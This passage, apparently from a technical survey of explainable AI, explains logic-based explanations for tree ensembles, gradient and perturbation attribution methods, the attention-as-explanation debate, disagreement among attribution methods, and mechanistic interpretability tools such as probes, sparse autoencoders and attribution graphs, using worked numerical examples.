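To find a sufficient set, the program starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For the Iris flower, it can free sepal length, which no tree uses, and sepal width, because versicolor still cannot score above 0.64125. Freeing petal length would let another species win, so the program fixes it again. It then frees petal width, so petal length alone is the sufficient set. One pass is enough, because a feature that had to stay fixed when more of the others were fixed must also stay fixed when fewer are.

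The order of the tests can affect the result. For the loan applicant, a program that frees debts first ends up with income and the guarantor, while one that frees the guarantor first ends up with income and debts. Both explanations are correct and nothing in the model favours either, so a lender that reports only one sufficient set has chosen which one to report.

### Running times and lengths

Izza and colleagues tested the method on 31 public datasets with between 4 and 64 features. For each dataset they trained a forest of 100 trees, with a maximum depth of between 3 and 6, and explained its predictions on a two-core laptop. These are some of the averages:

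| Dataset | Features | Classes | Nodes in the forest | Size of sufficient set | Seconds | Size of contrastive set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 3 | 1,446 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 2 | 3,910 | 6.0 | 0.04 | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| Spoken vowels | 13 | 11 | 10,176 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 2.1 | 0.87 |
| Spam | 57 | 2 | 4,614 | 18.2 | 0.11 | 3.8 | 0.21 |
| Sonar | 60 | 2 | 2,614 | 36.0 | 0.09 | 7.0 | 0.15 |
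| Handwritten digits | 64 | 10 | 6,198 | 35.2 | 2.78 | 10.6 | 0.87 |

On 29 of the 31 datasets, finding a sufficient set took less than a second on average. The slow cases mostly had many classes rather than many features. For boosted models with 50 trees per class, the MaxSAT method averaged 3.2 seconds and took at most 42 seconds. An older method, which combines logic with arithmetic in a single solver, averaged 16.7 seconds and once took almost 25 minutes.

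Tree depth is a harder limit because the encoding grows exponentially with it. Izza and colleagues consider their method unworkable at depths of about 8 to 10. They note that larger ensembles would not have been more accurate on their datasets, which may well be true but doesn't help someone who already has a larger model. TreeSHAP, by comparison, is fast even at depth 10.

A proof also depends on the software that produces it. Izza and colleagues left PyXAI, a competing library, out of their comparison because several of them had found in an earlier study that some of PyXAI's explanations were wrong or contained unnecessary features.

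### Why many small trees are hard to explain

These running times are much better than the worst case, which is bad even when the trees are tiny. Izza and colleagues show why with a construction from one of their proofs. It starts with a list of $n$ conditions, each of which requires a few yes/no features to have particular values. Each condition gets one small tree that votes yes when the condition holds, and another $n-1$ trees always vote yes. The forest then outputs yes exactly when at least one condition holds. Checking whether it always outputs yes means checking whether the conditions cover every possible input, which is coNP-complete even if each condition mentions only three features.

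Bassan and colleagues analyze five tasks: checking whether a set guarantees the prediction, finding the smallest contrastive set, finding the smallest sufficient set, counting the share of inputs that keep the prediction when some features are fixed, and computing SHAP scores. Their main results rest on different assumptions:

| Ensemble | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Many trees of constant size | No polynomial-time algorithm for any of the five tasks | P ≠ NP |
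| A fixed number of trees of any size | Polynomial time for every task except finding the smallest sufficient set | None |
| One tree | No polynomial-time algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient set | P ≠ NP |
| Two linear models | No polynomial-time algorithm for any of the five tasks | P ≠ NP |

The result for SHAP scores is compatible with the speed of TreeSHAP because the two concern different outputs. TreeSHAP explains the sum of the trees' outputs, while Bassan and colleagues consider the class that wins the vote, which can't be broken down tree by tree.

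A few trees are manageable because an algorithm can check every combination of one leaf from each tree. There are $m^k$ combinations for $k$ trees of $m$ leaves. Two trees of 1,000 leaves have a million combinations, which are easy to check, while 100 trees of 30 leaves have more than $10^{147}$. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones.

Linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, don't benefit in the same way. For example, given a list of numbers, one linear model can test whether a selection of them adds up to at least a target, and another can test whether it adds up to at most that target. Both tests pass only if the selection adds up to exactly the target. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the Subset Sum problem, which is NP-complete, even though each model is easy to read by itself.

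Bassan and colleagues show that, if FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm for any of the five tasks has a running time that is a polynomial in the size of the ensemble, with a fixed exponent, multiplied by a function of the number of trees, $k$. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. One reason to believe it is that it follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

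OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lower bounds that rest on it have lost their support, but none of the results above rest on it. Lance Fortnow points out in a blog post, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that a consequence of the hypothesis can still be true, and that the new algorithm does not improve on existing ones for Subset Sum. P versus NP remains open, and complexity theorists still use W[1]-hardness as evidence that a problem is difficult, as Siam does in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (2026).

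The refutation won't make explanations faster to compute, either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

### Impossible inputs and long lists

A guarantee that covers every possible input also covers inputs that never occur. Suppose a benefits model accepts anyone whose record says "retired" and refuses all other children. For a child who is not retired, being a child doesn't guarantee refusal, because the model would accept a retired child. The sufficient set must therefore include "not retired", even though no real child is retired.

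When people know such a rule, they can add it to the formula as a clause, alongside those that keep the thresholds consistent. But most regularities in data are only tendencies. For example, taller people usually weigh more, but a clause requiring this would exclude some real people.

Covering every input can help in an audit. Izza and colleagues put two copies of a forest into one formula and searched for two people who differ only in protected attributes, such as race, but receive different predictions. A forest trained on the Ricci dataset on public-sector employment had perfect test accuracy, yet the solver showed in about 0.05 seconds that such a pair exists. The two people may be imaginary, but the result shows that changing race alone can change the forest's prediction.

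Length is a more practical problem. Sufficient sets for the sonar data contain 36 features on average, and few people could make sense of that many. One way to shorten the sets is to require that the prediction hold for most inputs that share the fixed values, instead of all of them. If all combinations of the lender's three features are equally likely, high income alone leads to acceptance in 75% of cases, so it would be enough if the prediction had to hold in at least 70%. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) studies such sets for random forests and other models.

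If the probabilities come from realistic data, this approach also gives impossible inputs no weight. But that requires estimating how the features occur together, the same difficulty that arises with observational SHAP scores. Computing the exact percentage for an ensemble is #P-complete, which researchers believe is harder than checking an absolute guarantee. The approach also gives up the certainty that makes sufficient sets attractive.

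Some of the same researchers have developed another remedy, "inflated" explanations, which replace each exact value with a range. For the Iris flower, "petal length is 1.4" becomes "petal length is below 2.45". The range can't extend further because, at a length between 2.45 and 3, the model would predict versicolor instead of setosa for this flower by a narrow margin. A range tells the reader more than a single value does, but using ranges doesn't shorten a list of 36 items.

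Contrastive sets are often a better choice for readers who want a short explanation. They averaged 7 features on the sonar data, and searching for the smallest set can shorten them further. In forests that average class probabilities, this search cut the average size across datasets from 3.31 features to 1.66, and on the handwritten digits from 8.14 to 1.46. It raised the average running time from 3.5 to 18.1 seconds.

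### How far the proofs reach into neural networks

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a survey, reported that the method worked for forests with thousands of nodes but was still hard to scale to neural networks. Bassan and colleagues' results help explain the gap. An algorithm can quickly merge several networks into one larger network, so in the worst case a single network is already as hard to explain as an ensemble of them.

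Programs that verify networks often save time by calculating bounds on each unit's output instead of working through every case. The true value always lies within these bounds, but they can be too wide. In the three-unit network from the first section, with A fixed at 1 and B free, one unit adds between 0 and 2 and another subtracts between 0 and 2. Treating these ranges separately puts the output between −1 and 3, although the two effects always cancel. A program that relied on these bounds would keep B in the explanation, which would still guarantee the output but would include a feature it didn't need.

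*FAME* (2026) uses similar bounds, computed by abstract interpretation, so its explanations are minimal only as far as those bounds can show. It reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+, an earlier method. It also gives the first such explanations for a ResNet, a type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first explains a simplified version of the network, then restores detail where necessary.

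*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) speeds up the standard calculation by as much as ten times on small, fully connected networks. For larger convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, it relaxes the definition of an optimal explanation to allow for features that the verifier cannot settle in practice. Its guarantees concern robustness to perturbations of the input, so they are narrower than those for trees, which hold whatever values the free features take. The method covers only feedforward networks built from ReLU units, and large language models are far beyond its range. According to the paper, extending the method to other designs at scale will require better verification techniques.

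## Scores for the inputs of a deep network

Solvers can't yet prove much about large networks, but computing a rough score for every pixel or word takes little computing time. Most of the well-known scoring methods date from 2013 to 2017, and many were designed for image classifiers. Some use the network's gradients or activations, and others only run the network on altered inputs.

### Gradients and flat regions

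The gradient of an output with respect to an input feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Deep-learning software computes the gradients for all input features in a single backward pass through the network. In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's coefficient, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives the feature's contribution. Researchers applied the same product, gradient times input, to deep networks. The user only has to choose which output to explain.

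The gradient ignores everything except very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why this matters with a network of one input and one ReLU unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

If a network has a single input $x$, its output might rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stay at 1 for all larger $x$. This flattening is called saturation. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though the input has raised the output from 0 to 1.

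The gradient is still accurate for small changes, since moving $x$ from 2 to 2.1 doesn't change the output. In the three-unit network from the first section, the gradients at A = 1, B = 1 are −0.5 for A and 0 for B. They happen to be accurate for large changes too, since switching A to 0 raises the output by 0.5 and switching B to 0 doesn't change it. But they don't explain why the output is 1 here and −0.5 when both inputs are 0.

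### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, measures the prediction against a baseline input $x'$. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. For the one-unit network with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Other baselines give other scores for the same prediction:

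| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Distance to $x = 2$ | Average gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each score equals the output at $x = 2$ minus the output at the baseline. With several inputs, the scores add up to that difference, a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total of the scores within 5% of the difference in outputs, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

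"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that carries no signal, such as a black image, or vectors of zeros in place of the word embeddings. Neither baseline is neutral. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero, even in a photograph of a black cat. A row of zero vectors does not correspond to any sentence.

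The path can matter as much as the baseline. From A = 0, B = 0 to A = 1, B = 1, the three-unit network gives Integrated Gradients scores of 0.5 for A and 1 for B, the same as the SHAP scores for that baseline. Now consider another network:

$$-0.5 + 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(B - 2A)$$

The second network gives the same output as the first for all four combinations of A and B, but its scores are 1.5 for A and 0 for B. The scores differ because the path passes through points such as A = B = 0.5, where the two networks differ and no real case lies.

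Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averaging over several paths allows other ways to assign credit, including the Shapley value. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

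The method has found faults in networks. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. The researchers found that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about bonds, so the network really was treating those atoms alike.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and shares it out among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. In the simplest version, a unit's share is proportional to what it contributed:

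$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the upper layer, $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ below it, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. If two units contribute 2 and 1 to the unit above, they get two thirds and one third of its relevance. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large, so a common variant adds a small constant to it. The user must choose a rule for each type of layer.

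DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. In the one-unit network, changing $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the ReLU's input by −2 and its output by −1. DeepLIFT treats the ReLU as if it had a constant slope of 0.5 over that range, so $x$ gets a score of 1. This deals with saturation in one backward pass, but it ignores how the network behaves between the two inputs.

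Unlike Integrated Gradients, these rules can also give different scores to networks that compute exactly the same function at every point. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair. With $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ and a reference of zeros, the scores from DeepLIFT's standard rule are:

| Network | Output | DeepLIFT: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Integrated Gradients: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ | 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
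| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ | 1 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |

A description of internal computation should differ between these networks. But scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ don't show which units did what, so the reader gets unstable scores and learns little about the internals.

The families also overlap. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a common form of LRP matches gradient times input on ReLU networks without added constants, and that DeepLIFT's standard rule approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps shrink.

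### Heatmaps from a late layer

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional image networks. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids showing how strongly a pattern is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes one layer, usually the last convolutional one, and computes

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

where $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. A program then stretches the result to the size of the photograph and colours it in.

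In Grad-CAM, the user chooses the class and the layer. The method uses no information from the layers before the chosen one, so it can't show how the network recognized the pattern. The final ReLU also discards regions that count against the class. In a late layer the grid may be only seven by seven cells, which is why these heatmaps look blurry. If a photograph contains three dogs, the heatmap may highlight only one.

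### Running the model on altered inputs

LIME computes scores without using the network's internals, so it also works on a tree ensemble or a model behind a paid interface. It makes many copies of the input with some words deleted or some patches of the image greyed out, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and reports the coefficients as scores.

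The user has to decide what counts as a feature, how to remove one, and how quickly the weights fall with distance. The last choice can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose LIME explains the two-input model at A = 1, B = 1, "removes" an input by setting it to 0, and uses all four combinations:

| Weight lost for each removed input | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Divided by 4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
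| Divided by 9 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Nearly all | −0.5 | 0 |

The first row matches Integrated Gradients for the three-unit network, and the last row matches the network's plain gradient. A reader who sees only "A: −0.1" cannot tell how much of that score comes from the weighting. As Sundararajan and colleagues note, a narrow neighbourhood can also lie entirely in a flat region. LIME then has the same problem as the gradient.

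KernelSHAP sets the weights for the user, choosing those that make the regression return Shapley values. These weights are largest for copies that keep almost all or almost none of the features. The user still chooses a value function and baselines, and the method needs sampling unless there are only a few features. For images, users usually score a few dozen regions instead of thousands of pixels. Both methods ignore the model's internal computation, and their scores may depend on how the model responds to inputs unlike any it was trained on.

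### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights seemed to provide input scores without a separate explanation method. In the text classifiers of the mid-2010s, a recurrent network read the words one by one and produced a vector at each position. An attention layer then gave each position a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The classifier used the weighted average of the vectors. Papers printed the weights as heatmaps over the text, and readers could naturally take a dark, heavily weighted word as the reason for the prediction.

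Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that reading in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if it were right, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged only 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model without the recurrent network. This suggests that the correlation was low partly because the recurrent network adds information about neighbouring words to each word's vector before attention is applied.

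For the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and searched for other attention weights that gave nearly the same output. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste". Moving most of the attention to "was" left the predicted score at 0.01. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset, though much less often for patients whose hospital notes contained clear signs of diabetes.

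Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second test, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This was harder, but on the film reviews such a model matched the original's accuracy with substantially different weights.

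They also tested whether attention improved the score. On two news datasets, giving every word equal weight barely lowered it (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so little could be learned about attention from those datasets. Finally, they gave the weights to a simple network that processed each word without its context. On the film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights, so the original weights evidently held some information about which words were useful. On the anaemia data, however, the imitator's weights did just as well as the originals.

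The exchange settled that attention weights are not arbitrary, but that a heatmap of them can't be taken as the only faithful account of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness. Neither paper established how often a heavily weighted word drove the output.

Both papers drew their conclusions from recurrent networks. Transformers have many attention heads in every layer, so there is no single set of weights to show as an explanation. Attention rollout combines the weights across layers. But *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that methods using attention alone did notably worse on transformer text classifiers than gradients, which did worse than SHAP. However, Shapley values built from attention weights were competitive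 with ordinary SHAP scores.

### What survives in work on large transformers

Plain saliency maps and Grad-CAM were used mostly in the period of convolutional image networks, but the arithmetic behind several of these methods is still in use. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the internals of language models rediscovered gradient times input and renamed it "attribution patching". It is equivalent to Integrated Gradients with a single step. The researchers apply it to parts inside the network, where one backward pass scores every part at once.

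AttnLRP and RelP adapt LRP's rules to transformers, and *Matryoshka attribution* cites work in which RelP located neurons that affect a language model's output.

Integrated Gradients is still a common way to score words. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), a small comparison on a transformer classifier, used it as the main gradient method. KernelSHAP was awkward to apply because the text inputs had to be reshaped. The study used the KernelSHAP results mainly for qualitative analysis.

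### How often the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. The models were four classifiers for tabular data, a recurrent network that sorted news articles, and an image network. Where a method relied on sampling, the researchers used enough samples for the scores to settle, so chance explains little of what they found:

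| Data | Methods compared | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News text | Most pairs | Share of the top 11 words with the same rank | Below 0.1 |
| News text | Gradient and gradient times input | Share of the top 11 words in common | 0.61 |
| News text | LIME and each other method, averaged | Rank correlation | 0.273 |
| News text | KernelSHAP and each other method, averaged | Rank correlation | 0.113 |
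| Photographs, by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation | 0.898 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation | 0.001 |

The methods also disagreed on tables with few features. For a network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

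The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a feature, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients measure how much the feature contributed. On the tabular data, agreement was strong within each of these pairs and weak between them. LIME and KernelSHAP may agree on photographs partly because both remove the same regions, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is faithful to the model.

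But a person who wants to know why a defendant was rated high-risk still has to pick an explanation. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations chosen because they strongly disagreed. About a third of the reasons participants gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition, a criterion that favors plausible explanations.

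Newer studies of language models also found that methods disagree, although they didn't repeat the original design. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a variant of Integrated Gradients to rank candidate explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions. The two methods ranked the same candidate first only about a fifth of the time. Agreement was higher in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which scored 116 internal features of a sentiment model instead of words. SHAP and two gradient methods had rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 in that study.

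*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between methods to how they handle interactions and correlated features, and looks for regions of the data where the methods agree. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) instead combined ten methods on image networks. On ImageNet photographs, simple averaging did slightly worse than the best single method in a masking test (0.37 against 0.34, where lower is better). A vote among only the explanations that fitted its statistical assumptions scored 0.30.

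*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the network so that explanations from different methods agree more. This changes the model being explained, and two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

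## Neurons, features and circuits inside a deep network

Scores for pixels and words don't show what happens between a network's input and its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what information the activations in between hold and how one set of activations leads to the next. They disagree about the basic unit of analysis. Some study individual neurons, the hidden units of a network, while others first train a second network to find patterns spread across many neurons.

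### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes a network's activations as input. To find out whether a language model represents verb tense, for example, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the activations at one layer, and trains a probe to predict the tense from them. If the probe does well on new sentences, that layer contains information about tense.

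The network may not use that information, though. The three-unit network from the first section shows how this can happen. Its units compute ReLU(A), ReLU(B) and ReLU(A + B − 1). A probe that adds the first two activations and subtracts twice the third detects perfectly whether exactly one input is 1:

| A | B | Activations | Probe | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
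| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network never computes that combination. Its output layer multiplies the same activations by 1.5, 2 and −2, so changing the activations from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) reverses the probe's answer but leaves the output at 1. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

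This matters less if the probe is only a detector. A probe that flags harmful requests has to classify requests correctly, whether or not the model uses the same information. But probes can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, because someone has to choose the concept in advance and supply labelled examples.

### More concepts than neurons

Researchers can look for unexpected concepts by collecting the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly. Early results were discouraging because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous of these neurons, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

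The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. A toy model shows why this could pay. Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to store three concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0). It could give two concepts a neuron each and ignore the third. Or it could give each concept a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

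$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The two activations are then the sum of the directions of the concepts present. To recover a concept, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first concept is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network correctly recovers 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present, each comes out as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the network can't recover any of them.

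So overlapping works well when the concepts rarely occur together. If each concept is present independently with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. A network that stores only two concepts and always predicts $p$ for the third has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$.

| Probability of each concept | Error with three overlapping concepts | Error with two separate concepts |
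|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.0165 | 0.09 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |

Most concepts in language are rare. Few passages mention volcanoes, and fewer mention both volcanoes and tax law. Layers with thousands of dimensions also have room for vast numbers of directions that are nearly at right angles and so interfere very little. But when concepts share neurons, the network is harder to interpret. In the toy model, the first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts, so nobody could tell what it stands for by looking at it alone.

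The toy model shows that networks could benefit from superposition, but it doesn't show that trained networks use it. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For instance, two neurons could represent two concepts as perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron would then respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

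### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few internal features from a large dictionary. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

where each entry of $f$ is the strength of one internal feature, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Training minimizes

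$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalizes using many features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

Suppose the second concept in the toy model is present with strength 2, so the activations are (−1, 1.73), and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Some possible ways to rewrite them are:

| Features used | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
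|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| One per neuron, with strengths 1 and 1.73 | 0 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| The second concept's direction, with strength 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The second concept's direction, with strength 1.95 | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

Using the concept's own direction gives a lower loss than using the neurons. Over many examples, this difference leads training towards the three directions, although nobody supplied them. The penalty also builds some error into the method, because the loss is lowest when the strength is slightly below the true one.

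Researchers then label each internal feature by reading texts in which it is active. The size of the dictionary partly determines which concepts they find. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. A general feature can be inactive on examples that have their own specific features, so a feature for American cities might exclude New York and Los Angeles. A feature that looks meaningful is weak evidence of a learned concept, since autoencoders trained on random networks can produce such features too.

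Autoencoders can also yield thousands to millions of feature activations from even a short transcript, many of them about syntax, according to the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Anthropic researchers tried averaging the model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test transcript, the model wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest ordinary features concerned numerical reasoning, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language-model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were worse for telling one turn from nine others, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary features.

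### Tracing one output through the network

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network produced them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used a variant called a transcoder, which predicts the output of an MLP (the small network in each transformer layer) from its input, using a few internal features. Because the transcoder approximates a step of the computation, researchers can use it to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next.

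In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this to attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrived at one output token. They start by training a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for all the MLPs. Each feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

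Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output in layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell'}$ contains the strengths of the features in layer $\ell'$. The loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty on active features, as an autoencoder's does. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. On a smaller model with 18 layers, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases.

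A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain much by itself, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add an error term wherever its MLP output differs from the original model's, and they fix its attention weights at the original's values. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output, but this isn't evidence of faithfulness, because the correction would make even a poor replacement match.

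With these parts fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear. The graph has an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ with the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths between them. The edges into a feature add up to its input. Error terms also have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can say what they represent.

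A full graph may have millions of edges. To prune it, a program takes the absolute value of each edge's weight, rescales the weights of the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and adds up each node's influence on the output over paths of all lengths. It removes the nodes and edges with little influence. The default setting typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

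The same calculation can be applied to the three-unit network. At A = 1, B = 1, the units contribute 1.5, 2 and −2 to the output, apart from a constant. The third unit depends equally on A and B, so B gets 55% of the influence and A gets 45%. Yet changing B doesn't change the output. The graph describes the internal computation correctly, but a reader who took influence to mean the effect of changing an input would be misled.

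Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers Austin. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real.

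They also found that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes can be active before the second line begins. In a couplet ending with "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break between the two lines. They found such features in about half the poems they examined. For the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the rhyme or the replacement model lacked the right features.

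Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, the discoveries cover "only a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort. These are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements of coverage. They also calculate narrower scores, such as the share of influence from input to output that features rather than error terms account for, which was 61% for one example prompt before pruning.

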